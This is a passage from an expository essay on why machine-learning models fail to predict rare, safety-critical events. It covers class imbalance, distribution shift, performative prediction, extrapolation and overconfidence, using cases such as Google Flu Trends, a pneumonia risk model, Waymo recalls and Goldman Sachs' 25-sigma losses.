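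*b*₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

For the balanced compressor log, this correction subtracts ln 1,999, or 7.6, from the constant, which changes a predicted failure probability of 50% to 1 in 2,000. King and Zeng also corrected a bias that makes logistic regression underestimate rare events in small samples. Adjusting the constant makes the probabilities more realistic, but it doesn't change how the weeks rank from safest to most dangerous. It also requires the true rate τ, which we can estimate from five failures only to within a factor of about seven.

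A cost-sensitive loss penalizes each error according to its real cost. At the earlier costs of €1,000 per inspection and €1 billion per disaster, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster exceeds one in a million, assuming an inspection always prevents the disaster. With a base rate of one in 100,000, the operator should skip only cases that are at least ten times safer than average. The model has to identify these cases, and by the rule of three, confirming that their risk is below one in a million requires observing 3 million of them without a disaster.

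These methods can make better use of the recorded failures, but they cannot add information about failures that nobody recorded. If a cause of failure is absent from the log, there are no examples of it to copy or reweight. Under the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no calculation on a record can increase the information it contains about the world.

### An attempt to raise precision and recall together

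In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce missed disasters and false alarms at the same time. They trained models to predict failures in simulations of a spacecraft landing on the Moon and a two-legged robot walking over obstacles. Routine states outnumbered critical ones by about 12,600 to 1 for the spacecraft and 15,600 to 1 for the robot.

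Their method reduces the imbalance in stages. A first model learns to score critical states higher than routine ones, and the method discards every state that scores below a threshold. For the lander, this removed 95% of the routine states and kept 99.3% of the critical ones. A second model then learns to separate the critical states from the remaining routine ones. It has two branches, one trained on a balanced sample and the other on a random sample, so that it learns the features of both groups. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the last layers using only runs that ended in failure.

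The complete method correctly identified 99.18% of critical states and 99.06% of routine ones for the lander, and 93.09% and 91.66% for the walker. The last stage alone cut the lander's false alarms by about 40%. The method also outperformed three older ones.

At these settings, most alarms would still be false. If the test data are as imbalanced as the training data, the lander's 0.94% false-alarm rate would produce about 118 false alarms for every critical state, for a precision of about 0.8%. The walker's precision would be about 0.07%. Bai and colleagues do not report precision at these settings, and a stricter threshold would raise it but miss more failures. Because a simulator can produce as many crashes as the researchers want, their results are evidence that better training can reduce the effects of imbalance, but not evidence about what happens when failure data are scarce.

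### Does broader pretraining cover the gap?

Liu and Feng suggested that models with better general knowledge might avoid the curse of rarity. People usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours, presumably because they already know a lot about the world. Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text before anyone trains them to drive, so they might recognise a flooded road that is missing from the driving data.

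Waymo has released a dataset that lets researchers test part of this idea. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 short driving scenes that include road closures, animals, debris and cyclists losing control. To measure how rare such scenes are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

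For each test scene, a model plans the next five seconds of driving. Human raters have graded three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a plan close to one of them receives that path's grade. Plans further from the graded paths score lower, but never below 4.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of training for the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The scores below are for the 479 validation scenes.

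| Driving data added to the general model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.59 |
| 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan | 7.74 |
| 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes | 7.95 |
| Both | 8.12 |
| For comparison, the path the Waymo vehicle actually took | 8.13 |

General pretraining was not enough by itself, and a version with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse, at 5.40. The low score may partly reflect a lack of training in planning paths. Ordinary driving data accounted for about 85% of the improvement from 5.59 to 8.12, even though they came from a country where people drive on the other side of the road. This supports the idea that broad training helps with rare scenes. But 11 hours of rare scenes helped more than 83 hours of ordinary ones, and the model matched the recorded driving only when trained on both.

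A model can match the recorded driving's average score without being as safe. Because of the floor, even a plan that would hit a pedestrian scores at least 4. A model that scored 10 in 68% of scenes and 4 in the other 32% would average 8.08. The benchmark focuses on rare scenes, but its headline score is an average, which can hide the worst errors.

*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added driving-specific pretraining that included 240,000 questions and answers. The overall score rose only from 7.80 to 7.89, but the score on "Spotlight", a set of hand-picked difficult scenes, rose from 6.83 to 7.19. Standard reinforcement learning then raised the overall score to 7.98 but lowered the Spotlight score to 7.09. A refined version reached 8.06 overall and 7.25 on Spotlight. Some of these differences may be noise, since Spotlight is only one of 11 categories, but a gap of about 0.8 between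 the overall and Spotlight scores remained.

More recent results make it harder to credit language models with the progress. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports a score of 8.135 on the hidden test set, compared with 7.99 for Poutine in 2025. Its model writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and an added controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the plan, because even reasoning that looked correct could lead to a bad path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 8.110 for a small planner with no language model. The planner does use a pretrained image model, so the result is evidence against the need for a language model, but not against pretraining in general.

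All these tests use scenes that Waymo has already recorded, and even for recorded kinds of event, having examples does not guarantee correct behaviour. The dataset's categories include flooded roads, construction closures and uniformed people directing traffic. In 2026, Waymo recalled robotaxis over all three:

- Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads.
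- CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs closing the ramps.
- Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

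Waymo's recalls show that a developer can have recordings of a hazard and still operate cars that mishandle it. The recalls are not a direct test of pretraining, because Waymo's commercial software is not one of the research models. They are also compatible with the low crash rates in Waymo's safety data.

Correcting a known error can be difficult too. After its cars passed stopped school buses, Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that violations continued. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road safety agency found that most reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. The fix may still have helped, because a growing fleet encounters more school buses. For flooded roads, Waymo first tightened the weather restrictions on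 its cars, which reduces how often the software has to deal with a flood.

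## What has to stay the same for a prediction to hold?

A longer record or better training helps only if the next failure comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Testing a model on held-back data also relies on this. The score is a fair estimate of future performance if the training, test and future cases are all independent draws from one probability distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most machine-learning research relies on this assumption. Under it, standard theory guarantees that, with enough data, a model's error on its training data will be close to its true error.

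Records may not be independent even if the plant never changes. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates for ten weeks before a compressor breaks down. A random split puts about eight of those weeks in the training data and two in the test data, so the model can score well by recognising an episode from its training data, which it won't be able to do for the next worn bearing. Splitting the log by date avoids this problem, but the test data still can't include anything that happens after the log ends.

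### Three ways the process can change

The joint distribution of measurements *x* and outcomes *y* has two parts:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P*(*x*) is the probability of each set of measurements, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each outcome given those measurements. A distribution shift can change either or both.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a compressor whose log has no week colder than −20 °C might go through a much colder winter. The compressor behaves as it always would have at those temperatures, but nobody has checked the model's predictions for them. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a driverless train whose camera model detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists because the training images contained none.

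In a base-rate shift, failures become more or less common, but the warning signs before each failure stay the same. Suppose the operator lengthens the maintenance interval and failures become ten times as frequent. The model still ranks the weeks correctly from safest to most dangerous, but its probabilities are too low. Where it predicts a 1% chance of failure, the odds have risen from 1:99 to about 10:99, so the correct figure is about 9%. King and Zeng's adjustment of the constant term would correct the probabilities once someone knows the new failure rate.

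In concept shift, *P*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. The plant might fit a new type of bearing that vibrates strongly when healthy and runs quietly until it cracks. Each reading resembles earlier ones, but a strong vibration no longer indicates a failing bearing, and the measurements alone don't reveal the change.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much a model's error can grow between the source, which supplied its training data, and the target, where people use it. For every model *h* in a given class, such as all linear rules on nine measurements,

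error in target ≤ error in source + ½*d* + λ

The error in the source is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The distance *d* measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of models can distinguish. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of models, is ½*d*. An operator can estimate *d* without knowing any outcomes, as soon as new measurements arrive, in practice by training a classifier to tell old weeks from new ones. The distance is near zero if the classifier does no better than guessing. If it separates the weeks perfectly, as happens when every new week is colder than every old one, ½*d* is 100% and the bound no longer rules anything out.

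The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on source and target. If the new bearings reverse the meaning of vibration, no single rule works both before and after the change, so λ is large and a model trained on the old data will fail on the new. Nobody can calculate λ without outcomes from the target, because counting a model's errors there requires knowing what happened. A new user of a spam filter can provide those outcomes by labeling a few dozen messages, but for an oil well, getting them would require blowouts to happen.

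Ben-David and colleagues assume that the correct answers differ little between settings. That is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree on what it is, but much less reasonable for a refinery after a complete rebuild.

The bound is also too coarse for rare events. Suppose a plant has failures in 0.05% of weeks, and the three terms are 0.05%, 2% and 0.1%. The error is then guaranteed to be at most 2.15%, but a model could stay within that limit while missing every failure. Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds another term. For linear rules on nine measurements, with 10,000 weeks of data from each setting, that term is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. Real errors are usually far below these worst-case figures, so the bound is more useful for identifying the conditions that have to hold than for estimating the error.

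### What no algorithm can work out

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can get around these conditions by studying the new inputs. Even if *P*(*y* | *x*) has not changed, when only the distance or only λ is small, every algorithm has some target on which, with probability at least one half, it does no better than tossing a coin. If both are small, ordinary training is enough.

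A compressor example shows how the proof works. Suppose the log contains no failures and no weeks below −20 °C, and every week next winter will be colder than that. Imagine two possible worlds, one where the compressor always fails below −20 °C and one where it never does. Both fit the log, and both give the same temperature readings next winter. In each world, one simple rule correctly predicts both past and future, so λ is small. Whatever an algorithm predicts for the cold weeks, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

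An engineer who knew how the compressor's steel behaves in the cold could tell the two worlds apart. This is consistent with the theorems, which apply only to algorithms that lack such outside knowledge. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that models often adapt successfully in practice.

They also warn that a popular fix, giving extra weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs, can make predictions worse. In two examples that the algorithm cannot distinguish, this reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

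### Why a small shift matters most in the tail

Suppose pressure readings follow a normal distribution, and a pipe bursts at four standard deviations above the average. About one reading in 31,600 is that high. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the bursting pressure is 3.5 standard deviations above the new average, and about one reading in 4,300 is high enough to burst the pipe.

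| Level, in standard deviations above the old average | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after the drift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 161 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 times |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 53 million | 19 times |

In a bell curve, the increase grows with distance from the average. If the average moves by δ standard deviations, the density at *t* standard deviations above the old average changes by a factor of e^(*t*δ − δ²/2), which rises exponentially with *t*. A wider spread has a similar effect. If the standard deviation grows by 10% while the average stays the same, readings above the old four-sigma level become 4.4 times as common. Distributions with fatter tails are less sensitive to a drift in the average, although extremes are already more common in them.

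The drift barely changes average scores. A model that never predicts a burst is right 99.997% of the time before the drift and 99.977% of the time after it. A model that always predicts the old average pressure has a typical error only 12% larger than before.

A change confined to the tail is much harder to detect than a drift of the whole distribution. About 30 ordinary readings are enough to reveal a drift that moves the average by half a standard deviation. But suppose a new fault pushes one reading in 5,000 to five standard deviations above the average without affecting the others. Readings above four standard deviations again become about seven times as common, but the average moves by only a thousandth of a standard deviation. Detecting that shift in the average would take about 8 million readings, while the first burst would come after about 4,300 on average.

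### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Some shifts come from using the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then

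PR(θ) = average loss of model θ over cases from *D*(θ)

Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed and so ignores its dependence on θ.

Retraining responds to this effect but also adds to it. In an example with invented numbers that follows a calculation in the paper, suppose 70% of a high-risk group would default on ordinary terms, and each percentage point by which the bank's predicted default rate exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the actual rate. A bank that predicts 70% sees 75% default. It retrains, predicts 75% and sees 76.25%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 76.7%, where it matches the default rate that results. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

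A prediction that matches the outcome does not always have the lowest error. In this example, the average squared error is lowest if the bank predicts 90%, because that drives the default rate up to 80% and makes the group more predictable. A bank that minimised its error would therefore cause more defaults. In a related result, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

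Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the model changes the data distribution only slightly. Specifically, the change must be small enough that ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the distribution moves when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its gradient can change.

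One of their counterexamples applies to a compressor with a worn bearing. Engineers shut the machine down if its predicted risk of failure is above 50%, which prevents the failure, and keep it running if the predicted risk is below 50%, in which case it fails. After a shutdown, the model is retrained on data with no failure and predicts zero risk. Engineers then keep the machine running, it fails, and the retrained model predicts certain failure, so the predictions alternate forever.

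This problem is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The compressor does not meet that condition, because its outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses 50%.

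A useful safety warning often looks like a mistake because the predicted failure never happens. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) interprets such a prediction as the risk that would exist if nobody used the system. Naively retraining on later data introduces bias because the earlier model has already changed the outcomes, just as the engineers' shutdowns changed the compressor's vibration log.

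### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers examined the 50 million most common queries and kept the 45 that best matched official figures from 2003 to 2007. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that the estimates accounted for 91% of the national variation during that period.

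Then the swine flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009. Olson and colleagues measured the size of each outbreak by adding up how far the percentage of visits for flu-like illness rose above normal each week. By this measure, the first wave was 10.3 points in official surveillance data and 0.3 in Flu Trends. In New York City, which the wave hit hard, the figures were 55.5 and 1.3.

Concept shift was probably the main cause of the gap between Google Flu Trends' estimates and the official figures. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), by Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared searches before and during the pandemic. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the model's search volume, and during the pandemic they no longer kept pace with flu-like illness. The outbreak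 also started outside the usual flu season, when people with flu may search for different things. Part of the gap may have come from the official figures, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

Overfitting is another possible cause. Among 50 million queries, some will match a few flu seasons by accident or because they rise every winter. Google had tested the model on a season left out of the fitting and found a similar correlation, which its engineers took as a sign that they were not overfitting. But that season contained only seasonal flu, so the test could not show whether the model would work for a new virus in spring.

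Google retrained the model in September 2009 on data that included the first wave. The new version followed the national timing of the autumn wave closely but estimated only about three quarters of its size. In the 2012/13 season it estimated 73.2 points, 2.7 times the official 27.3. Olson and colleagues suspect that media coverage changed how people searched, but they could not check this because Google kept the search terms secret. Changes to the search engine, such as new suggested searches, could have had a similar effect.

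The correlation with official figures remained high that season (*R*² = 0.90) because correlation ignores scale. An estimate that is always 2.7 times the true value correlates perfectly with it.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program found a lower risk of death among patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, calls this the clinicians' probable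 explanation and adds that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

One of the project's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed, covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. A new model trained on it two decades later also linked asthma to lower risk, so a lack of data does not explain the pattern. Nor does a shift in the data, because none had occurred yet. A random test set would have shown the same lower risk for patients with asthma, because they had received the same care as those in the training data.

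Using the model would have caused the shift. The data contained the death rate of asthma patients who received the usual care, but the decision depended on what would happen if the hospital sent them home. If doctors had followed the model, they would have withdrawn the care that made its prediction accurate.

No patient was harmed this way, because the researchers noticed the rule and decided not to use the neural networks, which were the most accurate models. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't know what similar patterns the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see and change the weight on asthma.

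### August 2007

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its GEO hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*). He was explaining losses at a fund, although writers often quote the remark as evidence that banks' own risk models failed.

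If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a loss of seven standard deviations would occur about once in 3.1 billion years. Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* takes this figure from the same paper. A loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Even one such day would be overwhelming evidence that the calculation was wrong, so it is more useful to ask which part was wrong.

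The standard deviation may have been too small because it came from a calm period, but the error would have to be huge to explain the losses. If the true value had been five times as large, a 25-sigma loss would still have been a 5-sigma loss, expected about once in 14,000 years under a normal distribution. If it had been ten times as large, such a loss would have been expected about once in 160 trading days, but several in a row would still have been very unlikely.

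The normal distribution may also have been the wrong shape. A distribution with fatter tails would make a single extreme day much more likely, even if the market had not changed. But a run of several such days suggests that the days were not independent.

Goldman blamed deleveraging and limited liquidity, rather than news about the companies whose shares it held, in a report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). Funds that had borrowed money sold shares to reduce their debts. Because there were few buyers, these sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then had to sell too. On this account, the funds' trading changed the process their models had learned from. Goldman was explaining its own losses, and a single episode cannot show how much of the error came from this change and how much from the wrong distribution.

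In January 2015, Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, called a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". The cause of the shift was clearer this time. Switzerland's central bank had been capping the franc's value against the euro and removed the cap in a single announcement. The standard deviation had been small in earlier years largely because of the cap.

### When monitoring and retraining are enough

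The process does not have to stay the same forever if an operator can monitor the model for drift and retrain it. This often works, but it depends on how soon the change becomes visible and how much harm the errors do in the meantime.

Covariate shift can be visible immediately. *Planning for Mistakes* describes systems that check whether an input resembles their training data and switch to a backup if it doesn't. A base-rate shift may also change how often the model raises an alarm, but the effect is small if most alarms are false. If disasters went from one case in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the earlier detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise only about 9% more alarms. Concept shift may show up only in the outcomes, after the model has made mistakes.

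Detecting a change in an error rate, like measuring the rate itself, depends mainly on the number of errors. Suppose an operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the error rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, this takes about 180 cases, including 18 errors. If it rises from one missed disaster per 100,000 cases to two per 100,000, it takes about a million cases, including 20 missed disasters. Even a tenfold rise takes four or five errors to detect.

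A film-recommendation service might collect 20 extra bad suggestions in a second. If a drilling platform's blowout risk doubled from one a century to one every 50 years, 20 blowouts would take a thousand years on average. Pooling records from many platforms would shorten the wait only if the same change had affected them all, and 20 blowouts would still have to happen.

Flu Trends had fairly good conditions for retraining. Official figures arrived every week, one or two weeks late, and doctors kept reporting regardless of what Google estimated. Even so, the retrained model did not appear until late September 2009, after the first wave had ended. It was useful for the autumn wave, caused by the same virus, but not for the unusual season three years later. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google recalibrated the model again after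 that failure.

Retraining also requires outcomes that the model has not distorted. If a hospital had used the asthma rule, it could have corrected the rule only by learning from the deaths of patients it had sent home. When a compressor alarm works, the outcomes are misleading because each prevented failure is recorded as a false alarm.

Monitoring therefore works best where errors are frequent, quickly visible and survivable. *Planning for Mistakes* contrasts a thermostat setting, which a user can change back, with a death in a train collision. Many errors in dangerous systems are survivable too. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and its developer can learn from the violation. But if the first error after a change is likely to be a blowout, the operator has to detect the change from the inputs or the equipment. These can show that conditions are new, but the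 operator needs knowledge from outside the record to tell whether the new conditions are dangerous.

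## What does a model predict outside the range of its data?

When conditions go beyond anything in the record, the record alone cannot determine the prediction. Suppose a plant's data follow *y* = *x*² exactly for every *x* from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to know *y* at *x* = 2. The function

*f*(*x*) = *x*² + *c* · max(0, *x* − 1)

fits the data perfectly for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero up to *x* = 1. At *x* = 2 it equals 4 + *c*, which could be any number at all. More data between 0 and 1 would not rule out a single value of *c*. A learning algorithm still has to return one function, so its built-in assumptions choose the answer.

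### Four answers from the same data

A regression tree divides the range of *x* into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. Everything above 1 falls into the last interval, so the tree predicts about 1 at *x* = 2.

Each unit in a ReLU neural network outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so the network's curve consists of straight pieces. If the last piece matches the value and slope of *x*² at *x* = 1, where the data end, its slope is 2 and the network predicts 1 + 2 · (2 − 1) = 3 at *x* = 2.

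A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as random, with values that are strongly correlated at nearby points and nearly independent at distant ones. In a common version, the correlation at distance *d* is e^(−*d*²/(2*ℓ*²)), where *ℓ* is the length scale. If *ℓ* is 0.2, the correlation between *x* = 2 and the nearest data is about 4 in a million. The prediction therefore returns to the average the user assumed beforehand, usually zero, and the uncertainty returns to the width it had before any data. Even that width may be too narrow. With an assumed standard deviation of 1, the 95% range is roughly −2 to 2, which excludes the true value of 4.

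A model with the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*² needs only three exact points to find its coefficients, and it answers 4. But that is correct only if the curve keeps its shape. If *x* is the setting of a valve that is fully open at 1, *y* may level off there:

| Model | Prediction at *x* = 2 | Error if *y* = *x*² continues | Error if *y* levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 1 | −3 | 0 |
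| ReLU network continuing its last slope | 3 | −1 | +2 |
| Gaussian process, short length scale | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Quadratic formula | 4 | 0 | +3 |

Noise makes extrapolation harder even when the model has the right form. If 100 evenly spaced measurements each have a random error of about 0.1, the quadratic's standard error is 0.015 in the middle of the data and 0.3 at *x* = 2. Adding an unnecessary cubic term raises the standard error at *x* = 2 to about 1.7, although it barely changes the fit between 0 and 1.

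A model with the wrong form can still extrapolate quite well over a short distance. In the earlier wind example, the load grows with the square of the speed, so it rises by 49% when the speed goes from the record of 45 metres per second to 55. A straight line that continues the slope at 45 predicts a rise of 44%, so its load is only 3% too low. A tree predicts no rise, so its load is a third too low.

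Some assumptions give a range instead of a single value. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure how far two functions can differ outside the data when they agree within it. If neither can be steeper than *L*, they differ by at most 2*Lδ* at a distance *δ* from the data. If we know only that both always increase, they can differ by any amount.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes that a function's derivatives stay within the same limits outside the data as inside. For example, the slope of *x*² runs from 0 to 2 on data between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. If the slope stayed within those limits, the value at *x* = 2 would be between 1 and 3, but the true value is 4. Limiting the rate at which the slope changes, which is always 2 for this curve, gives exactly 4. The data cannot show which of the two limits will hold outside their range.

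### How neural networks extrapolate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimal steps, but their experiments with ordinary networks found the same pattern. Outside the training range, straight lines fitted the predictions with an *R*² above 0.99, and the predictions often became linear close to the data. The theorem does not determine the slope, so a real network might predict something other than 3 in the example above.

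Such networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they could extrapolate linear functions if the training data varied in every direction. Errors were much larger when one input had the same value in every training example, as gravity does in data on golf shots on Earth.

Researchers can improve extrapolation by building the right operation into the network. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer version did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues also found that networks designed for graphs could perform tasks such as finding shortest paths on larger graphs than those in training, if the design suited the calculation. Choosing that design requires knowing the task, just as adding physical laws to a model requires knowing the physics.

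### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Two models with the same design and test score can also disagree outside the range of their data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict held-out data about equally well. Testing on held-out data gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

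An epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D* is the average number of days they stay infectious. At first almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts, not β and *D* separately.

Suppose infections grow at 0.1 per day. A disease with β = 0.2 and *D* = 10 fits the early counts, and so does one with β = 1.1 and *D* = 1. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 0.4% in the second. Both forecasts use the correct equations, but knowing the right form is not always enough, because early case counts do not determine both β and *D*. The quadratic formula succeeded because data between 0 and 1 determine all of its coefficients.

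D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network with much broader pretraining averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but accuracy still varied about eight times as much between its copies as it did on ordinary images.

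They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

An operator can train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share an assumption. For example, fifty ReLU networks could all continue *x*² in a straight line and give answers near 3.

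### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

So far, "outside the data" has meant beyond the highest or lowest recorded value of one input. With many inputs, it commonly means outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the hull.

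A compressor with 100 independent sensors illustrates why. Suppose each sensor's readings follow a normal distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A new week's 100 readings form a point about √100 = 10 from the average. In that direction, the furthest of 10,000 earlier weeks is only about 4 from the average. The new week is therefore well outside the hull, even though there is only about a 2% chance that any of its sensors sets a record.

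More data hardly helps when the data has many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem implying that, for points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, it takes around 2⁵⁰/100, or 11 trillion, points to enclose most new ones. In their experiments with image datasets, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images also fell rapidly as they considered more dimensions.

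"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that being inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor indicator of whether a prediction will be accurate, since image models do well on test images outside it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that models can handle unseen extremes, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. A fair test of extremes would have to withhold them from training, as some weather researchers have done with the strongest storms.

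Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes that image models extrapolate at all. He found that most test images fall inside the convex hull of the training data in a network's last hidden layer, where the image has been converted into a more useful set of numbers. He also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, so both sides of the dispute reject the hull as the main criterion.

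For a safety decision, it is more useful to ask whether the data cover the mechanism that produces the outcome than whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the data. An unusual mix of ordinary sensor readings may put a week outside the hull, although the bearings wear exactly as before. In a week at −30 °C, the steel may have become brittle even if only one reading differs.

A model can also fail inside the range of its data. A compressor that has run safely at low and high speeds may shake violently at a speed in between, where it resonates. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a driving system encountering a damp road after training on dry and wet ones. He also points out that familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then proceed when the way is clear, but if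 a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it.

### Can a model detect that it is outside its range?

A natural safeguard would be to use a prediction only when the model is confident. But a classifier's confidence can rise as an input moves away from the data. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes whose scores differ by *s*, the higher probability is

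1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

Far from the data, a ReLU network's scores follow straight lines, so the difference between them usually keeps growing, and the network's confidence grows with it. With two classes, a difference of 5 between the scores gives 99.3% confidence, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. When they tested this on random noise, multiplying the noise by 1.5 was typically enough to produce 99.9% confidence from a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a network that recognises ten kinds of object, the factor was about 8.

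Overconfidence also occurs on ordinary images, although the theorem does not apply directly to them because pixel values have a fixed maximum. The object network's confidence averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its ten categories, compared with 95% on its own test images. Radial basis function networks, which rely on closeness to the training examples, avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues showed that they give roughly equal probabilities to every class far from the data, much as a Gaussian process returns to its original uncertainty.

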